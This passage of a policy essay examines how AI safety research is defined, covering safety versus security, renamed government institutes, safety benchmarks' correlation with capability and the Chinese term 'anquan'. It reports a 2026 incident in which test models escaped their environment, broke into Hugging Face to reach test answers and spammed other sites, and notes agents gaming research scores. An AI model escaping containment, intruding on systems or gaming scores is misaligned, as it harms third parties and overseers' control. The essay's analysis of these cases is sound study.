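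Robustness research is hard to assign for a different reason. Lin and colleagues put coping with natural changes under safety and withstanding deliberate manipulation under security. But an engineer who teaches a car to recognise damaged road signs may not care whether the weather or a vandal damaged them. Some methods improve both kinds of robustness, but others improve one and weaken the other, since training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair with ordinary inputs. Funders of "robustness" research should therefore ask which kind a project is meant to improve.

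The adversary may also be the model itself. *For Policy's Sake*, a post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, describes safety as protecting humans from AI and security as protecting AI from malicious humans. It then lists agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) that deceive people under safety, but agents that copy themselves or smuggle out their own code under security, though neither of these requires a malicious human. Self-copying is probably listed under security because a model copying itself resembles someone stealing it.

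### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, used only for internal research, could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets, which held answers to the test.

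Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, most of these actions were part of failed attempts, but the agents gained administrative access to internal systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

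CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* traces the agent behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion to 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that depended on files it could not reach. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal service. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue.

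For Hugging Face, this was a security incident, with an intruder to remove and systems to repair. For OpenAI, it is hard to identify an adversary. The adversaries Lin and colleagues list are all people: malicious hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. But OpenAI described the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", in a passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. The adversary test would therefore class one of the best-known break-ins of the year as a safety failure and only incidentally a security one, even though Hugging Face had to respond to it as a security breach.

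Counting the agents as adversaries could save the test, but it would also make any capable system that pursues its goal by forbidden means a security problem. Alignment, which Lin and colleagues place under safety, would then move to security, and safety would cover only machines that make mistakes.

Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI's controls. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, one of the security firm's experts, argued that OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting the internal service and did not add enough monitoring, which he called "nothing short of negligence". IANS advises companies to treat agents like privileged insiders, giving them as little access as possible and deciding in advance what behaviour counts as an incident. It also advises planning for agents that cause harm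 while pursuing legitimate objectives. This advice applies the standard security idea of an insider threat to cases without the malice that the adversary test depends on.

Recorded Future, another security company, called the incident "a failure of AI safety" as well as a failure of governance. However, it lists missing precautions that most security engineers would recognise as their own work: isolated networks, separate credentials, limits on resources, live monitoring and automatic shutdown.

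Safety researchers looked for the fault in what the models had learned to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the models had pursued their assigned goal, but in an unexpected way. This is reward hacking, as with the cleaning robot that switched off its camera. He saw no sign of the more worrying case, in which a model only pretends to pursue its assigned goal. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, said that models often take "the path of least resistance in spite of the rules given to them".

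The causes that OpenAI gave, as reported by Engadget, would also interest a safety researcher more than a network engineer. They include persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and agents adopting goals from one another. Some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place.

Others thought that both explanations let the humans off too lightly. An expert in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that switching off safeguards is "a human decision" and that the AI had followed its instructions. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET emphasised instead that the system had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the suggestion that a better test environment would have held the models by arguing that people who describe the event as anything other than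 a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. These explanations are compatible, because a system can be dangerous even if a human mistake let it escape.

OpenAI changed how it described the Hugging Face incident. It published its first notice, OpenAI (2026), under the heading "Security". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explained that it had "initially understood" the incident mainly as a security issue, and had since concluded that the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report in August called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

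The investigation used both security and safety expertise. OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check what the models had done on the affected networks, and with METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour and risks of advanced AI, to assess how the models had behaved. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also covers both hardening the company's research infrastructure and changing how it trains and audits models. A further part, on monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, seems to belong to both fields.

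A wider review by OpenAI found misaligned behaviour that stronger barriers might not prevent. Some agents had posted material on other organisations' websites, which could then need cleaning up. An agent can do this without breaking in if a website lets anybody post. OpenAI calls this behaviour "agent spam". In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), it places the behaviour outside "traditional security categories".

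It may be more useful to classify research by what it would change than by who caused the harm. A study of why agents persist with impossible tasks would change the model, so it is safety research. Work on isolating test environments is security research, whether the aim is to keep criminals out or agents in. This test will not settle every case either. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that the models' behaviour depends a good deal on a layer between the model and the network, and work on that layer could belong to either field.

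### Britain and America change the word

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nonetheless said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

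Those assurances are hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. When the government founded it in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that, until the institute was renamed, its remit still included the wider effects of AI on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and whether safety measures work.

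Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He had therefore dropped bias but kept loss of control, which belongs to safety under the adversary test. In most of the institute's stated priorities, the adversary uses AI against other people rather than attacking an AI system. "Security" in the new name seems to mean national security and crime prevention.

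The institute's later publications do not suggest that it gave up safety research. In March 2025, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first grant call under its new name, which invited work on "AI security and safety", including human oversight and the failure of critical systems. Hogarth described alignment and oversight as key open questions "in technical AI safety". In May, the institute's research agenda referred to the hardest technical challenges "in AI security", according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The AI Security Institute's current mission statement describes its subject as "the risks posed by advanced AI" rather than as safety or security. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says that the new name reflects a broader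 mandate, covering both safety and security.

It is less clear what happened to the work on bias. Kyle had assigned it to his department, but the UK government broke up that department in July 2026. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute to the Cabinet Office and responsibility for misinformation to the culture department, but does not mention bias in AI.

In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick rejected "censorship and regulations" that he said others had imposed under the guise of national security. CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks,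 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess the AI systems of rival countries and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

Lutnick did not name any research that would stop, but his list of examples is narrower than the institute's original purpose and includes neither accidents nor loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for both, though "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed. It would not exclude agents breaking into a company without instructions, which had been observed by July 2026.

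### Was the change a good idea?

Supporters of the new names argue that the names make the institutes' job clearer. The UK government said the focus would be "clearer than ever", and Kyle thought the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. An institute that tests whether models can help with biological weapons can say what it has tested, whereas one responsible for every social effect of AI would struggle to say when it had done its job.

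A less partisan name may also help an institute survive a change of government. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), some people had come to think of "AI safety" as including emotional harm, a highly partisan issue in America. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he worried that people would see AI safety as a question of censorship. The American institute, which was then facing possible staff cuts, survived under a new name, though nobody can know whether it would have survived under the old one. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" as a sign of bipartisan support.

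Carvao (2025) disagreed that the mission was continuing. He thought the American renaming marked a move from reducing long-term risks and accountability to the public towards innovation, speed and global competition. In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that bias had been dropped from the renamed institute's remit, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that the government would use superficial checks to approve models for military use, and wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic alongside the new name.

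The Center for AI Policy was more concerned about accidents. It compared a focus on misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane "and only worrying about who the pilot is", and warned of malfunctions in water systems, electricity grids and financial markets. It did not mind which word was used, as long as the institutes studied faults in AI systems as well as misuse. It noted that Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security.

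The critics were right about bias, which the British government openly said it was dropping. They seem to have been too pessimistic about accident research in Britain, given Kyle's letter and the grant call, although a call for proposals shows only what an institute hopes to fund. The worry about accidents is better founded in America, where Lutnick's examples were all threats normally associated with an enemy. An institute that kept strictly to such threats might have tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could help a criminal break into a company, but it would have had no reason to test whether the model would break into one without being asked.

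## How can safety research be told apart from capabilities research?

Much safety research also makes AI systems more capable. An email assistant that follows its owner's wishes more faithfully, for example, is also a more capable assistant. Researchers call this a capability spillover, or a "capabilities externality". It worries people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because safety work with a large spillover might speed up the development of dangerous systems more than it improves their safety.

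People have proposed distinguishing safety research from capabilities research by the researcher's intent, the topic, the effect on a system's general ability, or the safety gained compared with the capability gained.

### Intention and topic

Intention is the easiest test to apply to one's own work. Alignment research tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In an online debate about how to define it, one participant suggested classifying research as alignment if its goals are mainly about making AI aligned, and as capabilities if they are mainly about making AI more capable. This participant argued that people usually state their motives, whereas the long-term effects of their work are hard to predict. The test is useful for somebody choosing a career. For example, a programmer who plans larger training runs could instead study whether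 the resulting models would follow instructions.

The test works less well on other people's research. Richard Ngo, who had started the debate, gave the example of Chris Olah, a leading researcher in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work without learning whether he wanted to make AI safe or was just curious. The test would also count training a record-breaking model as safety research if a company did it to study the model's safety. Ngo worried that funders would end up paying people who said they held the right beliefs, and he thought that great breakthroughs had mostly come from curiosity.

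His critic replied that funders should judge proposals by whether the research would be useful rather than by motives. That is sensible, but funders then need another test. Results also do not always follow intentions. For example, developers adopted pre-training mainly to make models more capable, but it also made them more robust by several measures.

A paper's topic is easier to check than its author's motives, which is why ETO could count safety papers by subject. But one topic can contain both kinds of research. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, gives truthfulness as an example. Work on "truthful AI" usually aims to make models accurate (to have correct beliefs), calibrated (to be as confident as they should be) and honest (to state what they believe). Making models more accurate is ordinary capabilities research, so he recommends studying honesty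 instead. He makes a similar distinction within research on moral decisions. Teaching a model to use what it already knows about the world to weigh the consequences of an action should have little spillover into capabilities, but building a better predictor of consequences would be useful for almost anything.

### Ngo's definition

Ngo also doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that govern objects on earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too, including making them more powerful. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about where the danger comes from. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has defended work that Eliezer Yudkowsky would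 consider useless or harmful.

Ngo therefore classifies research by whether it aims to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. He compares this to cybersecurity, where ideally every programmer would write secure software, but in practice doing so takes different skills and a team that puts security first.

Ngo also asks whether the research tries to make a model work or to understand it, and in particular whether it studies what happens inside the model. He draws an analogy with the history of psychology, in which behaviourists studied how animals responded to rewards and punishments and ignored their mental states, while cognitivists tried to explain behaviour by what went on in the mind. He thinks most machine learning researchers are still behaviourists.

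Ngo defines alignment research as work that combines a focus on the worst case with the study of a model's cognition, and capabilities research as engineering to improve average performance. There is a spectrum between them, but he thinks most machine learning research belongs on neither side, because it improves performance at a narrow task, such as spotting cracks in railway track, and will not generalise far.

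The definition handles some cases well. Raising the share of an email assistant's drafts that users accept from 90% to 95% counts as capabilities research. Looking inside the model for the cause of a deletion that happens once in a million requests counts as alignment research, even if the researcher's only motive is a promotion.

But a project's place on Ngo's spectrum does not show whether it is worth doing. His critic saw no particular need for people to move from scalable oversight to highly theoretical work on the nature of agents. Ngo agreed and said feasibility should also count. Another researcher liked the general approach but thought Ngo put too much emphasis on understanding today's neural networks, since a different kind of AI that people understood from the start might be safer. Ngo accepts that placing each subfield on the spectrum is subjective. His definition also covers only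 alignment, so an audit of hiring software does not obviously fit.

### The rule against spillovers

Hendrycks and his co-author are more willing to judge research by its effects. They argue that safety researchers should avoid improving general capabilities, and should measure whether they have done so instead of trusting their intuition. They count abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions as general capabilities, but not specialised skills such as modelling the climate.

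Hendrycks examines which of the main research topics can make models safer without making them more capable. Training models to avoid gaining unnecessary power would tend to make them less capable, because it restricts their options. Nearly all methods for protecting image classifiers against manipulated pictures do not improve their accuracy on ordinary pictures. Lie detection is a less certain case, because a technique that reveals a model's hidden knowledge might also help someone get better performance from it.

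The rule allows a project that improves both safety and capability if it improves safety by more than the capability gain alone would have done. For example, image classifiers that are better at recognising ordinary objects also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, such as a picture of something they have never seen. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by training a better classifier. But if the trend continued, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would rank an anomaly as stranger than a normal picture only about 88% of the time. Improving on that would require work on anomaly detection specifically.

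Suppose a method raises capability by Δ*C* and safety by Δ*S*, and that past models gained β points of safety for each point of capability. The method's own contribution to safety is then Δ*S* − βΔ*C*. For example, if β is 0.5 and a method adds four points of accuracy and six points of anomaly detection, the accuracy gain accounts for two of the six points, and the other four are the method's own contribution.

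Whether an improvement counts as safety or capabilities depends on what one counts as a capability. Hendrycks and his co-author list following clear instructions as a capability, but alignment is usually defined as making a system do what its users intend. On their list, an assistant that stops misunderstanding its users has become more capable almost by definition. If "capability" meant only the range of tasks a system could perform, the same improvement might count purely as safety.

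The distinction also depends on how much one will let safety research advance capabilities in return for safety. Some safety researchers think the usual amount is too small to worry about, because more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. They argue that if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities research would speed up by less than a tenth, so their present work must accidentally speed it up by even less. The reply is that safety research has to bring forward a way of controlling dangerous systems by more than it brings forward the systems themselves. A project that brought both forward by a month would gain nothing. This seems right in principle, but nobody can measure how many months away either one is.

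### The "safetywashing" study

Safetywashing means presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. The paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a statistical way to identify which safety benchmarks (standard tests that researchers use to compare models) make this possible. The study, which Hendrycks co-wrote, measures the trend behind his rule.

Ren and his colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more.

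They then combined each model's 12 scores into one using principal component analysis, which, unlike an average, can give benchmarks different weights. It finds the weights that make the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. These weights are the first principal component, PC₁, and the capability score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. PC₁ accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, which suggests that a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

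Finally, they tested the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores. This compares the models' rankings on the two scores. If there are *n* models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), provided there are no ties. For example, if five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two are swapped, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%.

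For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. Some of their results for safety benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
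| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Coping with sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving chat answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
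| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks in the study had high correlations, so a company could improve its results on them by training a bigger model and then claim that it had made AI safer. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such benchmark, a version of a bias test with a correlation of 76.8%, as a measure of safety. They add that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when applying for grants, and that people tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety research.

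The figures also show that a paper's topic is a poor test of whether it is safety research. ANLI and GCG both belong to "adversarial robustness", but more capable models do better on ANLI and slightly worse on GCG. ETHICS measures whether a model knows what is right, not whether it behaves well.

Sometimes a better measure can remove much of the overlap. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. It penalises a model for being more or less confident than it should be, but it also adds a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 60% confident, and right 60% of the time, gets an extra penalty of 0.24. One that is always 90% confident, and right 90% of the time, gets only 0.09, so it scores better although it is no better calibrated. When Ren and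 colleagues used a measure without the extra penalty, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also think researchers should concentrate on problems with low or negative correlations. In a post about their study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), they reason that companies will make models more capable anyway, so problems with high correlations will tend to shrink without help.

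### What the correlations can and cannot show

A particular safety method can work even if safety and capability scores are highly correlated across models. Richer countries tend to have fewer road deaths per car, but that doesn't mean a seat-belt law saves nobody. To find out whether a method makes a model more truthful, researchers should test the same model with and without it. If its TruthfulQA score rises and its capability score does not, the method has improved whatever TruthfulQA measures, despite the correlation of 81.2%. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant, but argue that this has been a weak norm that people drop once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust companies' comparisons between models, but it doesn't justify dismissing a careful experiment on one model.

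The correlations may also reflect how companies happened to train their models. A reader, shash42, commented on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety work done on them. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could become positive. Someone could also change a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the authors, who posts as adamk, agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for later models. He called them a "practical starting point" for guessing which problems will persist, and thought they made most sense among models trained with similar methods.

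Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked about the slope of the line relating capability to safety. Scores on a safety benchmark could correlate strongly with capability but hardly vary from model to model, so nobody could use them to advertise a big advance. The author largely agreed that this matters.

The study's treatment of scalable oversight seems weaker. It includes GPQA because its creators hoped it would be useful for oversight experiments. Such an experiment might test whether people who cannot answer a hard question can get the truth from a model that can. Ren and colleagues instead correlated capability with models' own scores on GPQA, which do not measure this. Their result shows that GPQA tests capability, but not that research using it is capabilities research.

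Later studies raise the separate problem that safety may not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those claiming to measure the same capability consistently ranked models in a similar order, but those claiming to measure the same aspect of safety did not. The study does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

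*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three factors explained 77%. One of the three was a tendency to refuse requests, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found even less agreement among benchmarks for AI agents, with a median correlation of only 0.22, so it did not infer a general safety factor.

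These results make it hard to calculate a ratio of safety to capability. A method that makes a chatbot refuse more requests would score very well on one safety benchmark and show no benefit on another. A funder would first have to decide which kind of safety it wanted to fund.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known disputed case. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He intended it as safety research and hoped it would lead to ways of supervising systems that people could not easily evaluate. He argues that it is hard to work on advanced problems before anyone has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. Several more ambitious proposals also need the same ingredients, including "debate", in which AI systems argue against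 each other to help a person judge.

The case against RLHF is that it made AI more useful and so more profitable. People prefer answers from cleverer models, so training a model on their preferences partly trains it to be cleverer, and the high correlation for MT-Bench fits this. One critic of Christiano argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. On this view, ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft and advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

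Christiano replied that the difference between RLHF and simpler training on good examples was modest. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's convenient chat window, and to the fact that most people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. His "wild" guess was that his own work had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also thought that holding back useful methods could make progress more sudden later.

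Christiano and his critic agree that RLHF makes AI more useful, but disagree about what would have happened without the early safety work on it. Christiano is probably right that somebody would have developed the method eventually, but if so, his work also deserves less credit for the safety benefits. The best argument for his work is that it let people start on the harder problems earlier. He thinks work on RLHF should count as alignment research only if there is an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model that has the information to answer correctly but doesn't.

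### Interpretability

Interpretability fits Ngo's definition well, because it studies what happens inside a model. Ngo thinks Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone else. But another participant in the debate called Olah's work roughly irrelevant to alignment, and preferred interpretability researchers who start from a safety problem and look for techniques that would help solve it.

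It is unclear how much interpretability research also advances capabilities. The statistical test used by Ren and colleagues cannot settle this, because they left out research on transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks. An engineer who understands why a model fails at arithmetic may be able to fix it, but some interpretability research has no obvious use for making a better product.

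It therefore makes more sense to judge interpretability projects one by one. A tool that detects when a model is lying has a clear safety use, while a study of which parts of a network are redundant may be more useful for making the network cheaper to run. A count of papers would class both as "interpretability".

### An optimiser that is easier to predict

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes work on optimisers by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, supported by the Alignment Project, an international fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli hope a more predictable optimiser would let developers steer training towards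 an aligned model. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance.

*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) describes an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. An ordinary optimiser resembles a ball rolling into a valley, where height represents the model's error and friction slows the ball until it stops near the bottom. Energy Conserving Descent has no friction. Instead, the ball gets heavier as the error falls, so it slows down near the best solutions while its total energy stays the same. In theory, if the optimiser runs for long enough, the probability that it ends at a particular set of weights follows a known formula based on the error there. In the basic version, the probability is proportional to (*F* − *F*₀) raised to a negative power, where *F*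 is the error and *F*₀ is an estimate of the lowest error possible.

The optimiser had not worked well on transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. Some of a transformer's weights can rotate together without changing its output, and the optimiser wasted energy on these rotations. Silverstein and colleagues added fixed numbers to part of the network to give it a preferred direction. In tests on a small model with 124 million weights, the optimiser then performed competitively with a leading alternative that needs more memory. The added numbers also made it easier to see which kinds of words the model was emphasising.

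The paper's stated purpose is to improve transformers "to further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence", which makes it capabilities research by intention. The grant has a different aim, although it involves the same optimiser and a similar change to the network. Ngo's definition would also count against classing the project as safety research, because he expects most scientific work on optimisers to be useful mainly for designing better ones.

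There is a reasonable case for funding the project anyway. Developers are unlikely to adopt a safer optimiser if it trains models more slowly, so somebody has to test whether it is fast enough. But a company could use the optimiser for its speed and ignore the rest of the research. The safety benefit depends on whether predictability gives developers any real control over a model's goals, which is the least certain part of the plan. UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and did not list spillover into capabilities as a separate criterion. It could have reduced the risk by funding the experiments on control first.

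### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Two of the three work with Anthropic, which makes Claude. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

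Three to five benchmarks measured progress on each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, or (new result − old result)/(perfect result − old result). For example, a method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 scored 0.25. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that scored zero on one benchmark scored zero overall.

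The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because the people had only one attempt at each idea while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

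In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had brought that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The intention test is hard to apply to these agents. They optimise for whatever score people give them, so the only relevant intentions are those of the people who chose the benchmarks. If Chen and colleagues had replaced the jailbreak tests with mathematics tests, much the same set-up could probably have done capabilities research.

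The experiment also did not rule out spillovers. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that made it better. This makes sense if the aim is to find methods that developers will use, but someone following Hendrycks's rule would also want to know how much the models improved.

The agents may also help capabilities research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure quickly, and they warn that more serious ones may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, by Ren and colleagues, predicts that safety may receive only a small share of computing power once AI systems do most AI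 research, and argues against spending that share on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

Automation would also make it harder to check the figures that companies such as Anthropic give for their safety work. If the same agents worked on both jailbreaks and mathematics, an outsider would have to see which benchmarks they were using to know how much of their work was safety research. It would be harder still to decide how to count the cost of training the agents.

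## Have states and institutions agreed on shared terms?

States and institutions have agreed on many AI terms, but not on "AI safety research". They could reach three kinds of agreement. A glossary defines words for a particular document or conversation. A research agenda lists problems to work on, and people can accept the list without agreeing on what to call it. A definition with legal force determines who has to report something or pay a fine, which gives the people affected a reason to argue about its wording.

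There are several official glossaries and a research agenda, the Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in 2026. Laws define only related terms. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "AI system" and "serious incident" for all member states. It does not define AI safety research, and had little need to, because it exempts AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research. No treaty defines AI safety research either.

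### One Chinese word for safety and security

The adversary test, which assigns accidents to safety and attacks to security, relies on English having two words where Chinese has one, *anquan*. Chinese speakers can still make the distinction by adding other words, but a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" each time *anquan* is translated into English.

The choice between "safety" and "security" can vary even for a single remark. In November 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, told the American president, Donald Trump, that their countries should work together on the dangers of AI. He wanted to guard against "safety risks", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), or to prevent "security risks", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both relied on Xinhua,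 the Chinese state news agency, so they were presumably translating the same sentence. A reader applying the adversary test would think Xi was worried about malfunctions in the first version and attackers in the second.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* uses *anquan* in its title and throughout. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people use it. The inherent risks include models that nobody can explain, biased results, poisoned training data and stolen models. The risks of use include cyberattacks, help with making weapons, the manipulation of public opinion, and AI that eventually escapes human control. All of these are *anquan* risks, but Habli would assign several to security, and the Future of Life Institute's definition of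 existential safety would leave most of them out.

The same breadth can remain in English translation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, mostly uses "safety" and only sometimes adds "security". But it lists "insufficient interpretability" and "weak robustness" as "security vulnerabilities". Most English-speaking researchers would call the first a safety problem, and the second could be either. The report was written mainly at Chinese institutions, so *anquan* probably influenced the wording.

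The Chinese usage makes some incidents easier to classify. The Hugging Face break-in, which was hard to classify in English, was simply an *anquan* incident in Chinese. The disadvantage is that two governments can sign a statement about AI safety with different dangers in mind. If they ran a joint fund, they would discover the difference when the first applications arrived. A project on protecting models from thieves would obviously qualify for one government, but the other might not see why it counted as safety research.

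### The Singapore Consensus

Agreeing on a list of research problems avoids some of this difficulty, because people can describe each problem without deciding which word covers them all. On 26 April 2025, Singapore held a conference to agree on such a list. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, and *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the published result.

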